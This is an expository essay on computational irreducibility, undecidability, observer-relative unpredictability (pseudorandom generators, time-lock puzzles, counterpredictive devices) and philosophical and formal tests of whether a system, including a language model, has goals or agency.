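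Rule 146, for example, looks random. It makes a cell black if the three cells above it are 001, 100 or 111. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided its row into blocks of three and called a block black only if all three of its cells were black. Three adjacent black cells can arise only from five adjacent black cells in the row above, so after three steps a block is black only if it and both neighbouring blocks were black at the start. The blocks therefore follow Rule 128, under which black regions shrink from the edges. Anyone interested only in large black regions can predict Rule 146 easily.

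Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules. The 16 failures were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, along with their mirror images and colour-reversed versions. They suspected that they had failed only because they lacked computing power. The number of steps in their search grew as 2^(2^N) for blocks of N cells. *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata* (2020) used a faster search and found 56 more coarse-grainings with larger blocks, but could not rule out others.

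Some successful coarse-grainings predict very little. Rule 110 never produces the block 01010, so it can appear only in the starting row. If we call that block black and every other block white, all the blocks are white after one coarse step, as under Rule 0. This prediction is always correct, but it rules out only that one block. Other coarse-grainings of Rule 110 keep all its long-term complexity. In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), Israeli and Goldenfeld report that they could merge only two of the 64 possible states for blocks of six cells, and could eliminate 1,131 of 4,096 for blocks of twelve.

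Tabatabaei Ghomi goes too far in concluding from this work that irreducibility disappears whenever we take a coarse-grained view. Nobody in these studies reported a coarse-graining of Rule 30, and some simplified versions of Rule 110 remain as complex as the original. Whether a coarse-graining is useful also depends on which details the user needs. One that predicts where the large black regions will be doesn't help someone who needs to know the colour of a particular cell.

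### How irreducibility differs from undecidability

Irreducibility concerns how much work it takes to find a process's state at a given time, whereas a class of questions is undecidable if no algorithm can always answer them, however long it takes. However, Israeli and Goldenfeld's 2006 paper uses "irreducible" and "undecidable" interchangeably, and Tabatabaei Ghomi thinks the halting problem is the closest reading of Wolfram's idea.

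Some questions about a process can be undecidable even if the process has an excellent shortcut. Take any Turing machine M and build a process with a clock and a display. At time t, the display shows "yes" if M has halted within log₂ t steps and "no" otherwise. The process does this by running M for one more step whenever the clock reaches a power of two. To find out what the display will show at time 2^1000, we only need to run M for 1,000 steps. But the display will eventually show "yes" if and only if M halts, so no algorithm can determine for every M whether the display will ever show "yes".

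Conversely, a question can be decidable even if there is no shortcut to its answer. For example, we can always find out whether the central cell in row n of Rule 30 is black by running the rule for n rows, but nobody knows a much faster way. Someone may still find one, and then the example would no longer hold.

The time hierarchy theorem, which grew out of Hartmanis and Stearns's work, provides examples that do not depend on this. Zwirn and Delahaye cite one consequence: there are yes-or-no problems that a machine can always solve in a time on the order of n² log² n, where n is the length of the input, but that no machine can always solve in a time on the order of n². A program that solves such a problem always halts, so the problem is decidable, yet no method can be much faster on every input. (This proves only that there is no large shortcut, not that every method must follow nearly the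 same path, as Zwirn and Delahaye's definition requires.)

All four combinations are therefore possible:

| | Every question of this kind is decidable | Some questions are undecidable |
|---|---|---|
| Large shortcut | What is row n of Rule 158, starting from one black cell? | Will the display ever show "yes"? |
| No large shortcut on all inputs | The problems from the time hierarchy theorem | Will a universal Turing machine halt? |

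The programs from the time hierarchy theorem also show that lacking a shortcut is not sufficient for agency. Such a program only needs to run another program for a limited time and output the opposite answer. It has no goals and does not weigh options. This argument would hold even if someone found a shortcut for Rule 30.

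## When a program is unpredictable only to some observers

Undecidability is a property of a class of questions and irreducibility is a property of a process, regardless of the observer, but many of the surprises people have with software depend on what the observer knows. A program can follow a simple rule, and there can be an excellent shortcut for predicting its behaviour, yet it may still baffle one person while another knows exactly what it will do next.

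We can treat unpredictability as a relation between a system, a question about it and an observer. The observer is whoever or whatever makes the prediction, with certain information and computing power, a deadline and a required precision. A system is unpredictable to that observer if the observer cannot do noticeably better than guessing when answering the question to that precision by the deadline.

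If a chess engine always searches to the same depth, someone without its code can only guess its next move from its past games. With the code and an equally fast computer, they could calculate the move, but they would get the answer only as the engine plays it. A faster computer or an hour's head start would give them the answer in time. A less precise prediction is also easier, since even a beginner can often predict that the engine will recapture a queen, if not which piece it will use. It also matters whether the engine receives the prediction before it moves. If its programmer has made it avoid any announced move, nobody can announce its move correctly, however much they know, as long as it has another legal move.

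In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson (2013) accepts that predictability varies with the observer, so he asks what any physically possible observer could predict. Ordinary software is predictable by that standard because someone who knows its inputs can run a copy first.

### Pseudorandom generators and the next-bit test

A pseudorandom generator is unpredictable because the observer lacks one piece of information, the seed. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give the exact definition that cryptographers use. A generator G stretches a random seed s of k bits into a longer string of n bits. A test D is any program that reads n bits and outputs 0 or 1, and whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of k. G is pseudorandom if, for every such test, this difference is negligible:

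|P(D(G(s)) = 1) − P(D(u) = 1)|

Here u is a string of n fair coin tosses. "Negligible" means that as k grows, the difference eventually falls below 1/k, 1/k², 1/k³ and 1 over every higher power of k.

Andrew Yao showed in 1982 that this definition is equivalent to the next-bit test. A generator passes if no program with the same limit on its running time can predict the next bit from the earlier ones with a success rate more than negligibly above one half.

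A generator that fails the next-bit test also fails the definition. Someone who could guess 60% of its bits could test any string by guessing each bit in turn and counting successes, because guesses about coin tosses would be right only about 50% of the time. To prove the converse, suppose a test outputs 1 on generated strings of 1,000 bits ten percentage points more often than on coin tosses. If we replace the generated bits with coin tosses one at a time, starting from the end, the 1,000 replacements together lower the test's chance of outputting 1 by ten points, so at least one of them lowers it by a hundredth of a point or more. The test's output therefore depends slightly on whether the bit in that position is the real one, and a predictor can use this to guess that bit correctly slightly more than half the time.

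An observer with enough computing power could also defeat the generator by trying every seed. With a 128-bit seed, a computer that tried 10^18 seeds a second would take hundreds of times the age of the universe to try them all. Nobody has proved that generators meeting the definition exist, though modern cryptography depends on the assumption that they do. If such generators exist, the sorting program that picks items at random must run almost as fast with their pseudorandom picks as with truly random ones, because otherwise an observer could tell the two apart by timing the program.

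### Repeated squaring and the time-lock puzzle

In other cases the observer knows the rule and the starting state but has no shortcut to later results. For example, a program might start with 3, square it, keep only the remainder after dividing by 253, and repeat the process with each result. The first ten results are 9, 81, 236, 36, 31, 202, 71, 234, 108 and 26. The third is 236 because 81² is 6,561, which leaves a remainder of 236 when divided by 253.

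Ten squarings raise 3 to the power 2^10, or 1,024. Anyone who knows that 253 is 11 × 23 can reduce this exponent. By Euler's theorem, 3 to the power (11 − 1) × (23 − 1) = 220 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 253, so we can subtract 220 from the exponent without changing the final remainder. Doing this four times gives 144. Since 144 = 128 + 16, we need only the results of the seventh and fourth squarings, which are 71 and 36. Their product is 2,556, which leaves a remainder of 26.

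This saves only two steps out of ten, but the saving grows with the number of squarings. A million squarings give an exponent of 2^1,000,000, which reduces to 56, and 3^56 leaves a remainder of 3. With numbers this small, an onlooker could get the same answer by noticing that the results return to 3 after every twenty squarings. If the number were suitably chosen and hundreds of digits long, the results would not repeat within a human lifetime, and nobody knows a practical way to find its factors.

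Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996), in *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, used this to send messages into the future:

1. Alice multiplies two large secret primes, p and q, to get n.
2. She estimates how many squarings a second the recipient's computer can do, and multiplies by the number of seconds she wants the message to stay secret. This gives the number of squarings, t.
3. She encrypts the message with a random key, and hides the key by adding to it the result of squaring a starting number a, modulo n, t times.
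4. She publishes n, a, t, the hidden key and the encrypted message, and erases p and q.

Suppose n has 2,048 bits, the recipient's computer does a million squarings a second, and Alice wants a delay of thirty days. The recipient must do about 2.6 trillion squarings. Alice knows the factors of n, so she can make the puzzle with only about 3,000 multiplications, which take a few thousandths of a second.

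Buying more computers hardly helps the recipient, because each squaring needs the result of the one before. A faster computer does help, so the delay is only approximate. Rivest and colleagues did not prove that there is no other shortcut. Cryptographers have since shown that, for a restricted class of methods, finding any speed-up is as hard as finding the factors.

In 1986, Lenore Blum, Manuel Blum and Michael Shub published a pseudorandom generator that uses the same squarings. In its simplest form it outputs 1 for each odd result and 0 for each even one, so the ten results above give 1100101000. When n is realistically large, someone who sees only these bits cannot guess the next one noticeably better than chance, provided that factoring is as hard as it seems. Someone who knows n and the latest result can compute all the later bits, but only by doing every squaring. Someone who also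 knows the factors of n can go straight to the billionth bit.

The example also shows that a computation can lack a *known* shortcut without being irreducible. For any particular n, there is a fast program with the factors written into it, even if nobody has that program. Repeated squaring modulo that n is therefore not computationally irreducible, although the recipient has to treat it as if it were.

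### What a limited observer can learn

Finzi and colleagues wanted to measure how much of a set of data an observer with limited computation finds random and how much it can learn from. They consider programs that assign probabilities to possible data and run within a time limit T. The best program, P*, is the one that minimises the sum of two lengths in bits: the length of the program itself, and the average length of the data when the program's probabilities are used to compress it. For data X:

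- Epiplexity, the learnable structure, is the length of P*.
- Time-bounded entropy, the part that stays random to the observer, is the average of log₂(1/P*(X)).

Suppose a generator turns a 128-bit seed into a million bits. The output has a Shannon entropy of only 128 bits, because there are only 2^128 possible seeds. Finzi and colleagues prove that for an observer limited to polynomial time, the time-bounded entropy of pseudorandom output is almost as large as its full length, here about a million bits, so this observer finds the output almost completely unpredictable. The epiplexity, which measures how much structure the observer can learn from the output, is close to a small constant, since the observer can do no better than a very short program that treats every bit as a coin toss. Unpredictable output is therefore not a reliable sign of a complicated process behind it.

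The rules of chess are short, and an observer with unlimited computing power could work out perfect play from them. AlphaZero, a program that learned from the rules and from games against itself, ended up with a large network and superhuman skill. Shannon's measure of information suggests that it learned almost nothing, because the rules already determined everything, but for an observer with limited computing power there was a great deal to learn.

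Giving an observer more information can reduce what is left to learn. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) describes a deterministic simulator of market crises from which a risk model can learn a lot, because the model receives only the simulated prices and has to find the patterns in them. If the model also receives the simulator's code, the epiplexity of those prices (the structure left to learn) can collapse. The code of a pseudorandom generator does not help in the same way, because the observer needs the seed.

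Some systems are unpredictable mainly because predicting them requires very precise measurement. Take a number between 0 and 1, double it, drop any whole part, and repeat. In binary, each step moves the digits one place to the left and discards the leading one. An observer who has measured the starting number to ten binary digits knows none of the current number's digits after ten steps. More computing power doesn't help, and each extra digit measured extends the prediction by only one step. Physicists describe systems that magnify small errors this quickly as chaotic. An observer may still learn how often a chaotic system's values fall within each range, as Finzi and colleagues point out. Software is easier to predict in this respect, because its starting state is a finite list of digits that someone with access can copy exactly.

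### The box that does the opposite

The remaining feature to vary is whether the system receives the prediction. In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, the philosopher Ismael (2019) imagines a box with a red light and a green light. Its input is a prediction of which light it will flash, and it flashes the other one. A single NOT gate, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, is enough to build this box. If we connect a predicting computer's output to the box's input, the computer will always be wrong, even if it has a complete description of the box and unlimited computing power.

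In *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, Rummens and Cuypers (2009) express the problem in symbols. Let P be the announced prediction and A the box's action, each either 0 or 1. A correct prediction requires P = A, but the box ensures that A = not-P, so a correct prediction would require P = not-P, which is impossible.

Some systems can be told a correct prediction of what they will do. With one binary input and one binary output, a device can respond in four ways: always 0, always 1, the same as the input, or the opposite. Only the last rules out a correct announcement. If we count every possible way of responding to n options equally, the share that rules out a correct announcement is (1 − 1/n)^n, which is a quarter for two options and always below 37%. Rummens and Cuypers therefore seem too pessimistic when they expect that, in general, no correct prediction will exist if an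 action depends on the prediction.

Publishing an election forecast can change the vote, and how voters react determines whether any published forecast can be correct. Suppose that publishing a forecast of f% for a candidate leads to a vote of 66 − 0.2f%. A published forecast of 55% will then come true. Suppose instead that the candidate gets 45% if the forecast shows a win, because some supporters don't bother to vote, and 55% if it does not. Every published forecast will then be wrong. Herbert Simon had shown that correct public forecasts are sometimes possible, and Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, used a jump of this kind in the voters' response to limit that result.

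### The debate about the box

The philosophical debate was first about people. Donald MacKay argued in 1960 that even in a deterministic world, a person's choice is "logically indeterminate" until they make it. He held that a prediction of the choice is true only if it would still be correct if the person heard and believed it. Rummens and Cuypers think critics refuted this view, because it makes a prediction's truth depend on something that may never happen. For example, "The thief will walk into the trap" can be true even though the thief would stay away if he heard it.

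Scriven argued that a person could defeat a prediction without being told what it was. He imagined someone who wants above all to avoid being correctly predicted, and who has the same information as the predictor and enough computing power to repeat the predictor's calculation. This person works out the prediction and does something else. Scriven concluded that no amount of knowledge would make such a choice predictable. He did not think this required anything special about people, and noted that a computer could easily be programmed to do the same.

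Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, replied in 1966 that Scriven's argument tacitly assumes the predictor and the avoider can both have enough computation at once. The predictor needs enough to work out what the avoider will do, including the avoider's own calculation. The avoider needs enough to repeat the predictor's calculation and then act on it. If each has to do more steps than the other, they cannot both have enough, and whichever can do more will succeed. For every predictor there may be an avoider that escapes it, but it does not follow that one avoider escapes every predictor. The contrary programs in the halting proof have the same limitation.

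Aaronson makes a similar point using the time hierarchy theorem. A program that takes about n^2.0001 steps can simulate any program that takes n² steps, so Alice needs only slightly more computing power than Bob to predict him. She also has to keep the prediction from him, but she can seal it in an envelope for him to open after he acts. Aaronson thinks that if she could do this reliably, it would change Bob's view of himself about as much as hearing the predictions in advance.

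Rummens and Cuypers avoid the race between calculations by fixing a time at which the predictor must announce its answer, early enough for the box to respond. Extra speed then makes no difference. They distinguish a predictor inside the world, whose announcement is a physical event with effects, from an imaginary one outside it, whose prediction affects nothing. The outside predictor can predict the box's output without difficulty. For example, if the computer announces 0 whenever it finds no correct answer, the box will output 1. The computer can calculate this too, but announcing it to the box would make the prediction false.

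Suppose a box must show either red or green and is built to falsify predictions announced to it. An engineer who keeps her prediction to herself can still predict the box perfectly. If two observers announce different colours, one of them must be right. Scriven noted that a system built to avoid predictions can falsify at most n − 1 different predictions when it has n options.

Ismael asks why determinism doesn't guarantee a perfect predictor inside the world. Part of her answer is that nobody inside the world can know enough. To be sure what will happen here in an hour, we would need to know about everything now within a light-hour of us, and light from most of those events has not arrived yet. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could predict the whole future, but it does not seem to explain the box. Dorst points out in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* that a box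 could tolerate small errors, for example by flashing green whenever a lever is within a certain range. Someone who knew the state of the table and the wiring, and could rule out interference, would know enough to predict such a box but still could not correctly tell the box what it would do.

The other part of Ismael's answer, that the prediction interferes with the event it concerns, fits better. She uses it to criticise Lloyd's computational explanation of the feeling of freedom. In her view, even if a decision were easy to compute, the computation would not settle it, because the person could use the result as a reason to decide differently. This obstacle differs from Lloyd's and disappears if the person never sees the result.

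Dorst proposes that the laws of nature are only patterns in the whole history of the world, so nobody can know them all in advance if a working box lies in the future. He concedes that there may be nothing to explain beyond a logical impossibility. That impossibility seems enough to explain the case of a NOT gate on a table.

Victor Gijsbers has argued that every version of the paradox stems from undecidability, and the box does resemble the contrary program in the halting proof. But Rummens (2022), in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability*, replies that some versions are fully decidable. The NOT gate supports this reply, because we can list all its behaviour in two lines. The box can contradict any prediction that reaches it in time, without the infinite class of programs that the halting proof needs.

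Rummens and Cuypers conclude that this kind of unpredictability is not sufficient for freedom. It is not sufficient for agency either, because the NOT gate has it but has no goals and compares no options. Rummens and Cuypers suggest that people can also accept or reject a prediction depending on the circumstances. For example, someone might go along with a prediction unless they discovered that the predictor was using it to manipulate them. A single XOR gate can imitate the last step, accepting or rejecting the prediction. If its second input stands for "manipulation detected", the gate reverses the prediction when that input is 1 and repeats it when it is 0. Anything resembling agency would have to lie in how a system recognises manipulation and why it objects.

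### The three notions compared

| | Undecidability | Computational irreducibility | Observer-relative unpredictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative to | A class of yes-or-no questions | A process and all possible methods of computing it | A system, a question and an observer |
| Does more computing power remove it? | No, since it holds for every algorithm, however fast the computer | No, though a faster computer can still finish before the process does | Sometimes: a search could find a generator's seed, but no amount of power produces a correct announcement to the box |
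| Does more information remove it? | No, though a proof can settle a single case | No, since it remains even when the observer knows the rule and the starting state | Often: the seed or the factors are enough, but knowing the box's wiring is not |
| A non-agent that has it | Coloured tiles | A program from the time hierarchy theorem, in the sense that it has no large shortcut | A pseudorandom generator, or a NOT gate that receives the prediction |

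## What makes a program an agent with goals

Few people would call coloured tiles, NOT gates or pseudorandom generators agents, although all are unpredictable in some way. Explaining what they lack is harder, and philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several tests for whether a system has goals. In most of these tests, a system has a goal to the extent that the goal helps us predict or explain its behaviour. Surprising behaviour therefore usually counts against agency unless it serves the goal.

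### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. The physical stance uses the laws of physics and the thing's material make-up. The design stance assumes that the thing will work as its designers intended, which is how most people predict when an alarm clock will ring. The intentional stance, the best-known test of agency, has four steps:

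1. Treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its situation.
3. Work out what it ought to want.
4. Predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants if the beliefs are true.

Dennett holds that a system really does have beliefs and desires if treating it as a rational agent that has them reliably predicts its behaviour across many situations. He includes some machines, and writes that a chess computer won't take your knight if it knows that doing so would lead to losing a rook.

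Dennett does not count a lectern as having beliefs and desires, although the strategy seems to work on it. We could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and we would correctly predict that it will not move. His reason is that we already knew it would stay put and invented the beliefs and desires to fit.

He also considers the objection that chess moves are unpredictable. A typical position allows many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen are reasonable. If there are 36 legal moves, someone who can narrow them down to six has raised their chance of guessing correctly from one in 36 to one in six, even if they can't tell which of the six is best.

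### Surprising moves and a predictable win

The outcome of a chess game can be much easier to predict than the moves. In *Belief in Intelligence*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines Garry Kasparov playing a weaker grandmaster. Yudkowsky would make the same guess about either player's next move, since he can only look for a good move himself. His belief that Kasparov is the better player affects only his prediction of who will win. Similarly, a passenger in an unfamiliar city may not know which way the friend driving will turn at each junction, but can be confident of reaching the airport.

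Yudkowsky has also imagined an opponent that is as hard to predict as Kasparov but plays badly. A weak player writes down, for every position, how likely he thinks Kasparov is to make each move, and a computer picks its moves at random with those probabilities. The weak player is exactly as uncertain about the computer's next move as about Kasparov's, yet he expects to beat the computer and lose to Kasparov. If the computer makes a move he thought unlikely, it is probably a blunder, but if Kasparov makes one, the weak player has probably missed a threat.

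A strong chess engine's moves surprise most people, but we can predict that it will win because we know what its search aims at. The surprise alone is little evidence that the engine has goals, since a randomised opponent's moves are just as surprising.

A predictable outcome isn't enough for agency either. A marble dropped into a bowl will end up at the bottom, whatever path it takes. But if we glue a ridge across the bowl, the marble may get stuck behind it, whereas a friend who finds a road closed will take another one.

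### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. Their observer compares two kinds of explanation. A "device" explanation gives a rule that leads directly from inputs to outputs. An "agent" explanation names a goal and assumes that the system usually takes one of the best actions for achieving it. If the two kinds start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

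P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

where M_g is the probability of the observed behaviour under the agent explanations, averaged over the possible goals, and M_d is the corresponding average for the device explanations.

They tested this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. The agent explanations had four goals, one for each balloon. The device explanations could use only the triangle's last move and what was directly in front of it. This gives 24 situations with four available moves in each, so there are about 3 × 10^14 fixed rules. The table shows how badly each kind of explanation fitted, measured as minus the natural logarithm of the behaviour's probability, so lower numbers mean a better fit.

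| Behaviour | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going round in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Heading for one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent, if goals can change |
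| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, with probability 0.92 |

The direct route to the balloon was about 940 times as probable under the agent explanations as under the device explanations. The random moves fitted both badly. Treating all four directions as equally likely at every step would have scored 100 × ln 4, or about 138.6, which is better than either. The 92% for "device" therefore means only that the agent explanations fitted worse, not that the device explanations fitted well. In this experiment, the least predictable behaviour gave no support to agency.

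A system can count as an agent by this test even if it only reacts to its inputs. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the network that proposes moves in the Go-playing program AlphaGo. The network can play well without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be a huge list of numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a lot. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the room near the set temperature".

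### Whether the system would adapt

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this method considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe stops the water, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. They propose that agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently.

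"Discovering Agents" gives the example of a mouse on the middle square of three. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chooses only 75% of the time and otherwise slips the other way. Choosing right gets it the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and choosing left gets it the cheese 30% of the time. If the experimenter instead puts the cheese on the left 90% of the time and lets the mouse learn this, a mouse that is an agent will start choosing left. It should also change its choice if the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way.

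Kenton and colleagues conclude that a thermostat alone is not an agent, because it would not adapt if its actions had different effects. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch the cooler on in cold rooms. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. Similarly, a program trained by reward and then frozen is not usually an agent by this definition, but the training process is. This is an odd use of the word "agent", but it correctly identifies where the adaptation happens. Whether a chess engine is an agent would depend on how it was built. It would adapt to a change in how knights move if it searched ahead using whatever rules it was given, but not if the old rules were built in.

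This test doesn't require unpredictability. Imagine a program that presses each of two levers once every morning and for the rest of the day presses whichever one gave more coins. If we swap the levers overnight, the program changes its behaviour. It passes the test even though anyone who knows what the levers do can predict every press. A pseudorandom generator fails because it produces the same digits whatever effects they have.

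### Measuring goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how much better we can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by treating all available actions as equally likely.

The goal alone doesn't tell us how competent the system is, so the measure considers every level of competence. For each level, it uses the most random behaviour that would achieve that much success, which avoids building in further assumptions. For a single decision among N moves, this gives

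MEG = the maximum over β of the average of [ln p_β(move) − ln(1/N)]

where p_β(move) is proportional to e^(β × the value of the move), and the average is over the moves the system actually makes. If β is zero, the predicted behaviour is completely random, and if β is large, the prediction is that the system will nearly always choose the best move.

Suppose that there are four moves, of which one is right (value 1) and three are wrong (value 0). A program is right 70% of the time and makes each wrong move 10% of the time. The best prediction has e^β = 7, because this gives the right move a probability of 7/(7 + 3), or 0.7. The score is then

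0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.1 + ln 4 ≈ 0.45.

| How the program chooses among the four moves | MEG |
|---|---|
| Always right | ln 4 ≈ 1.39 |
| Right 70% of the time, with errors spread evenly | 0.45 |
| Uniformly at random | 0 |
| Always wrong, with errors spread evenly | 0.29 |

A program that is always wrong gets a positive score because β can be negative. Consistent failure is unlikely to be an accident, so MacDermott and colleagues count it as goal-directed too. The score is lower than for a program that is always right, because there are three ways to be wrong.

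Under this measure, a system scores lower when its behaviour is harder to predict from the goal, and completely random behaviour scores zero. If two of the four moves were right and a program always picked one of those two at random, it would succeed every time but score only ln 4 − ln 2, or 0.69. Success is weaker evidence of a goal when it is easier to achieve by chance. MacDermott and colleagues found this effect in a simulated world where a program had to reach a target without falling off a cliff. As they enlarged the target from one square to four, the program's score for that goal fell. When they allowed other possible goals, the score stayed high, because the program always went to the nearest target squares and so appeared to have a narrower goal.

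The measure depends heavily on what counts as a goal. If a goal can be any pattern in the system's own actions, every deterministic program gets the maximum score. A pseudorandom number generator, for example, would be perfectly directed at producing the digits it produces. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by defining goals by the effects of actions. They also warn that a low score may only mean that the researchers didn't consider the right goal.

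### Goals and beliefs in language models

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates a language model's goal-directedness from its ability. The method tests a model on subtasks to find out what it can do, then checks whether it uses those abilities in a larger task. For example, a model may be able to estimate a quantity accurately by taking many measurements but stop after one. Its poor result would then show a lack of goal-directedness rather than a lack of ability.

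*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests a model's behaviour and also examines its internal representations. Behavioural tests alone cannot distinguish two systems that act alike in every situation researchers try, but examining their representations may show which of them would keep pursuing the goal in other situations.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) investigates whether attributing beliefs to a model lets an observer predict its decisions in new situations. The probabilities that models stated reflected the beliefs behind their decisions fairly well, especially for highly capable models. But *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that attributing beliefs to language models can be much harder than attributing them to people or animals, because a change of context easily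 changes what a model seems to believe, and models readily treat the description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. This kind of unpredictability is evidence against agency on Dennett's criterion, since we have less reason to credit a model with stable goals if we can't tell from one prompt to the next what it will aim at.

### Agency relative to a frame

The tests give different results for thermostats, and the results depend on which goals and alternatives the tester considers. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that this dependence is unavoidable. They start from four conditions for agency: the system has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts its actions to its inputs in pursuit of those goals. They argue that judging each condition first requires a further decision, and they call the four decisions together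 a reference frame.

- **Boundary.** A learning program may use a pseudorandom generator to vary its actions, and we can count the generator as part of the program or as part of its surroundings.
- **Source.** Whether an action originates in the system depends on which causes we include in our description.
- **Goals.** Even a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20° fits the goal of setting it to 20°, so we need a principle for excluding trivial goals.
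- **Adaptation.** A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change.

Whether a program is predictable can depend on where we draw its boundary. If we count the random number generator and its seed as part of the program, the program is deterministic. If we leave them out, the same program receives what looks like a stream of random inputs. Moving the boundary doesn't change what goals, if any, the program has.

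Abel and colleagues call these decisions arbitrary, which seems too strong. They also ask which principles for choosing a frame are defensible, and suggest that predictive or explanatory power might be one. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work. Even if they are right, depending on a frame is different from depending on what an observer can predict. Two people who use the same frame should agree about whether the lever program is an agent, even if only one of them can predict its next press.

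### Whether unpredictability returns indirectly

Dennett's reason for excluding the lectern suggests the objection that agency requires unpredictability after all. If the intentional stance is worth using only when we can't predict a system in simpler ways, then agents are by definition systems we can't predict mechanically.

The philosopher Christian List, in *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025), treats intentional agency as one of three conditions for free will. He describes a chess computer that considers every legal move and picks the one with the highest rating. We could say that it has options and a goal, or we could describe it without either, as a fixed rule that assigns a next position to every position. List thinks the second description works equally well and is by some standards simpler, so crediting the computer with free will would be an over-interpretation. But if an AI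 system were so complex that non-intentional explanations were "practically infeasible", he thinks we could treat it as we treat people.

The chess example is less clear than it looks. Written out in full, the fixed rule would need an entry for each of the more than 10^40 possible positions. The obvious way to shorten the rule is to say that the computer picks the move with the highest rating, but this reintroduces the goal. List acknowledges this possible objection in a footnote.

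Whether a mechanical explanation is feasible also depends on who is attempting it. If agency depended on that explanation being infeasible, a chess engine could stop being an agent when someone bought a faster computer, even though the engine hadn't changed. List avoids this result by suggesting that the success of an intentional explanation can indicate agency without being what agency consists in, just as a driving licence indicates that someone can drive but is not the ability itself. The difficulty of mechanical prediction would then affect how we identify agents, but not which systems are agents.

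Dennett discusses a more extreme version of the problem, which he credits to the philosopher Robert Nozick. In this version, Martians can predict everything people do by calculating the movements of subatomic particles. They don't need the intentional stance to predict us, just as an engineer doesn't need it to predict a thermostat. *Dennett and the Intentional Stance* describes the objection that a person would then be a true believer relative to us but not relative to the Martians.

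Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something real. Suppose a stockbroker phones in an order for 500 shares in General Motors. The Martians predict every movement of his fingers and vocal cords. But the effect on the market would have been the same if he had moved in countless other ways, or if another broker had placed the order. Anyone who doesn't see this has missed a pattern, even if all their predictions are correct.

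The pattern also makes prediction possible with very little calculation. Dennett imagines a human who overhears Mrs Gardner on the phone with someone who is bringing the boss home within the hour, and whom she asks to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive within an hour carrying two people and a bottle. To make the same prediction, a Martian has to calculate the whole journey, including how the driver avoids a collision by slowing down at a junction.

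It is disputed how far this reply makes agency independent of the observer. According to *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, Dennett holds that no observer-independent fact settles whether a system is an agent, but that how well the stance works for a given observer is an objective fact. In *True Believers*, however, Dennett rejects the idea that something could be a believer for one observer and not for a cleverer one. He says we are free to adopt the stance or not, but its success or failure is objective.

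The Martians also create a difficulty for Dennett's treatment of the lectern. They already know what we will do, just as we already know what the lectern will do. If that doesn't stop us from being agents, it can't be what disqualifies the lectern. Kenton and colleagues' test gives a better reason, which is that the lectern would stay put whatever the effects of doing so, regardless of how much an observer can predict.

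A technical point from Orseau and colleagues also supports Dennett. If an observer ignores computing time and accepts any program as a "device" explanation, some of the accepted programs will contain a general routine for working out what an agent with a given goal would do. The observer can then use that routine to describe any agent as a device, which lengthens the description by at most the length of the routine. A Martian could therefore avoid the word "agent", but the shortest mechanical explanation might still contain a goal.

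Even if the objection succeeded, it would show only that one kind of unpredictability is necessary for agency, not that it is sufficient, because the intentional stance must also work where mechanical prediction fails.

### Goals of the system's own

Some theorists think these tests leave out where goals come from. A thermostat keeps a room at 20° because someone set it to 20°, and nothing is at stake for the thermostat if it fails. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that accounts based on the intentional stance establish at most functional or "as-if" agency.

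Abel and colleagues' four conditions come mainly from a 2009 paper by Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde, who connect goals with self-maintenance. In their view, an agent regulates its exchanges with its surroundings in ways that help keep it in existence. A bacterium that fails to find food will die, so finding food is good for the bacterium itself, whatever an observer thinks. The biologist Johannes Jaeger argues that organisms can set their own goals because they continually build and repair themselves, whereas people supply an algorithm's goals and the environment it runs in.

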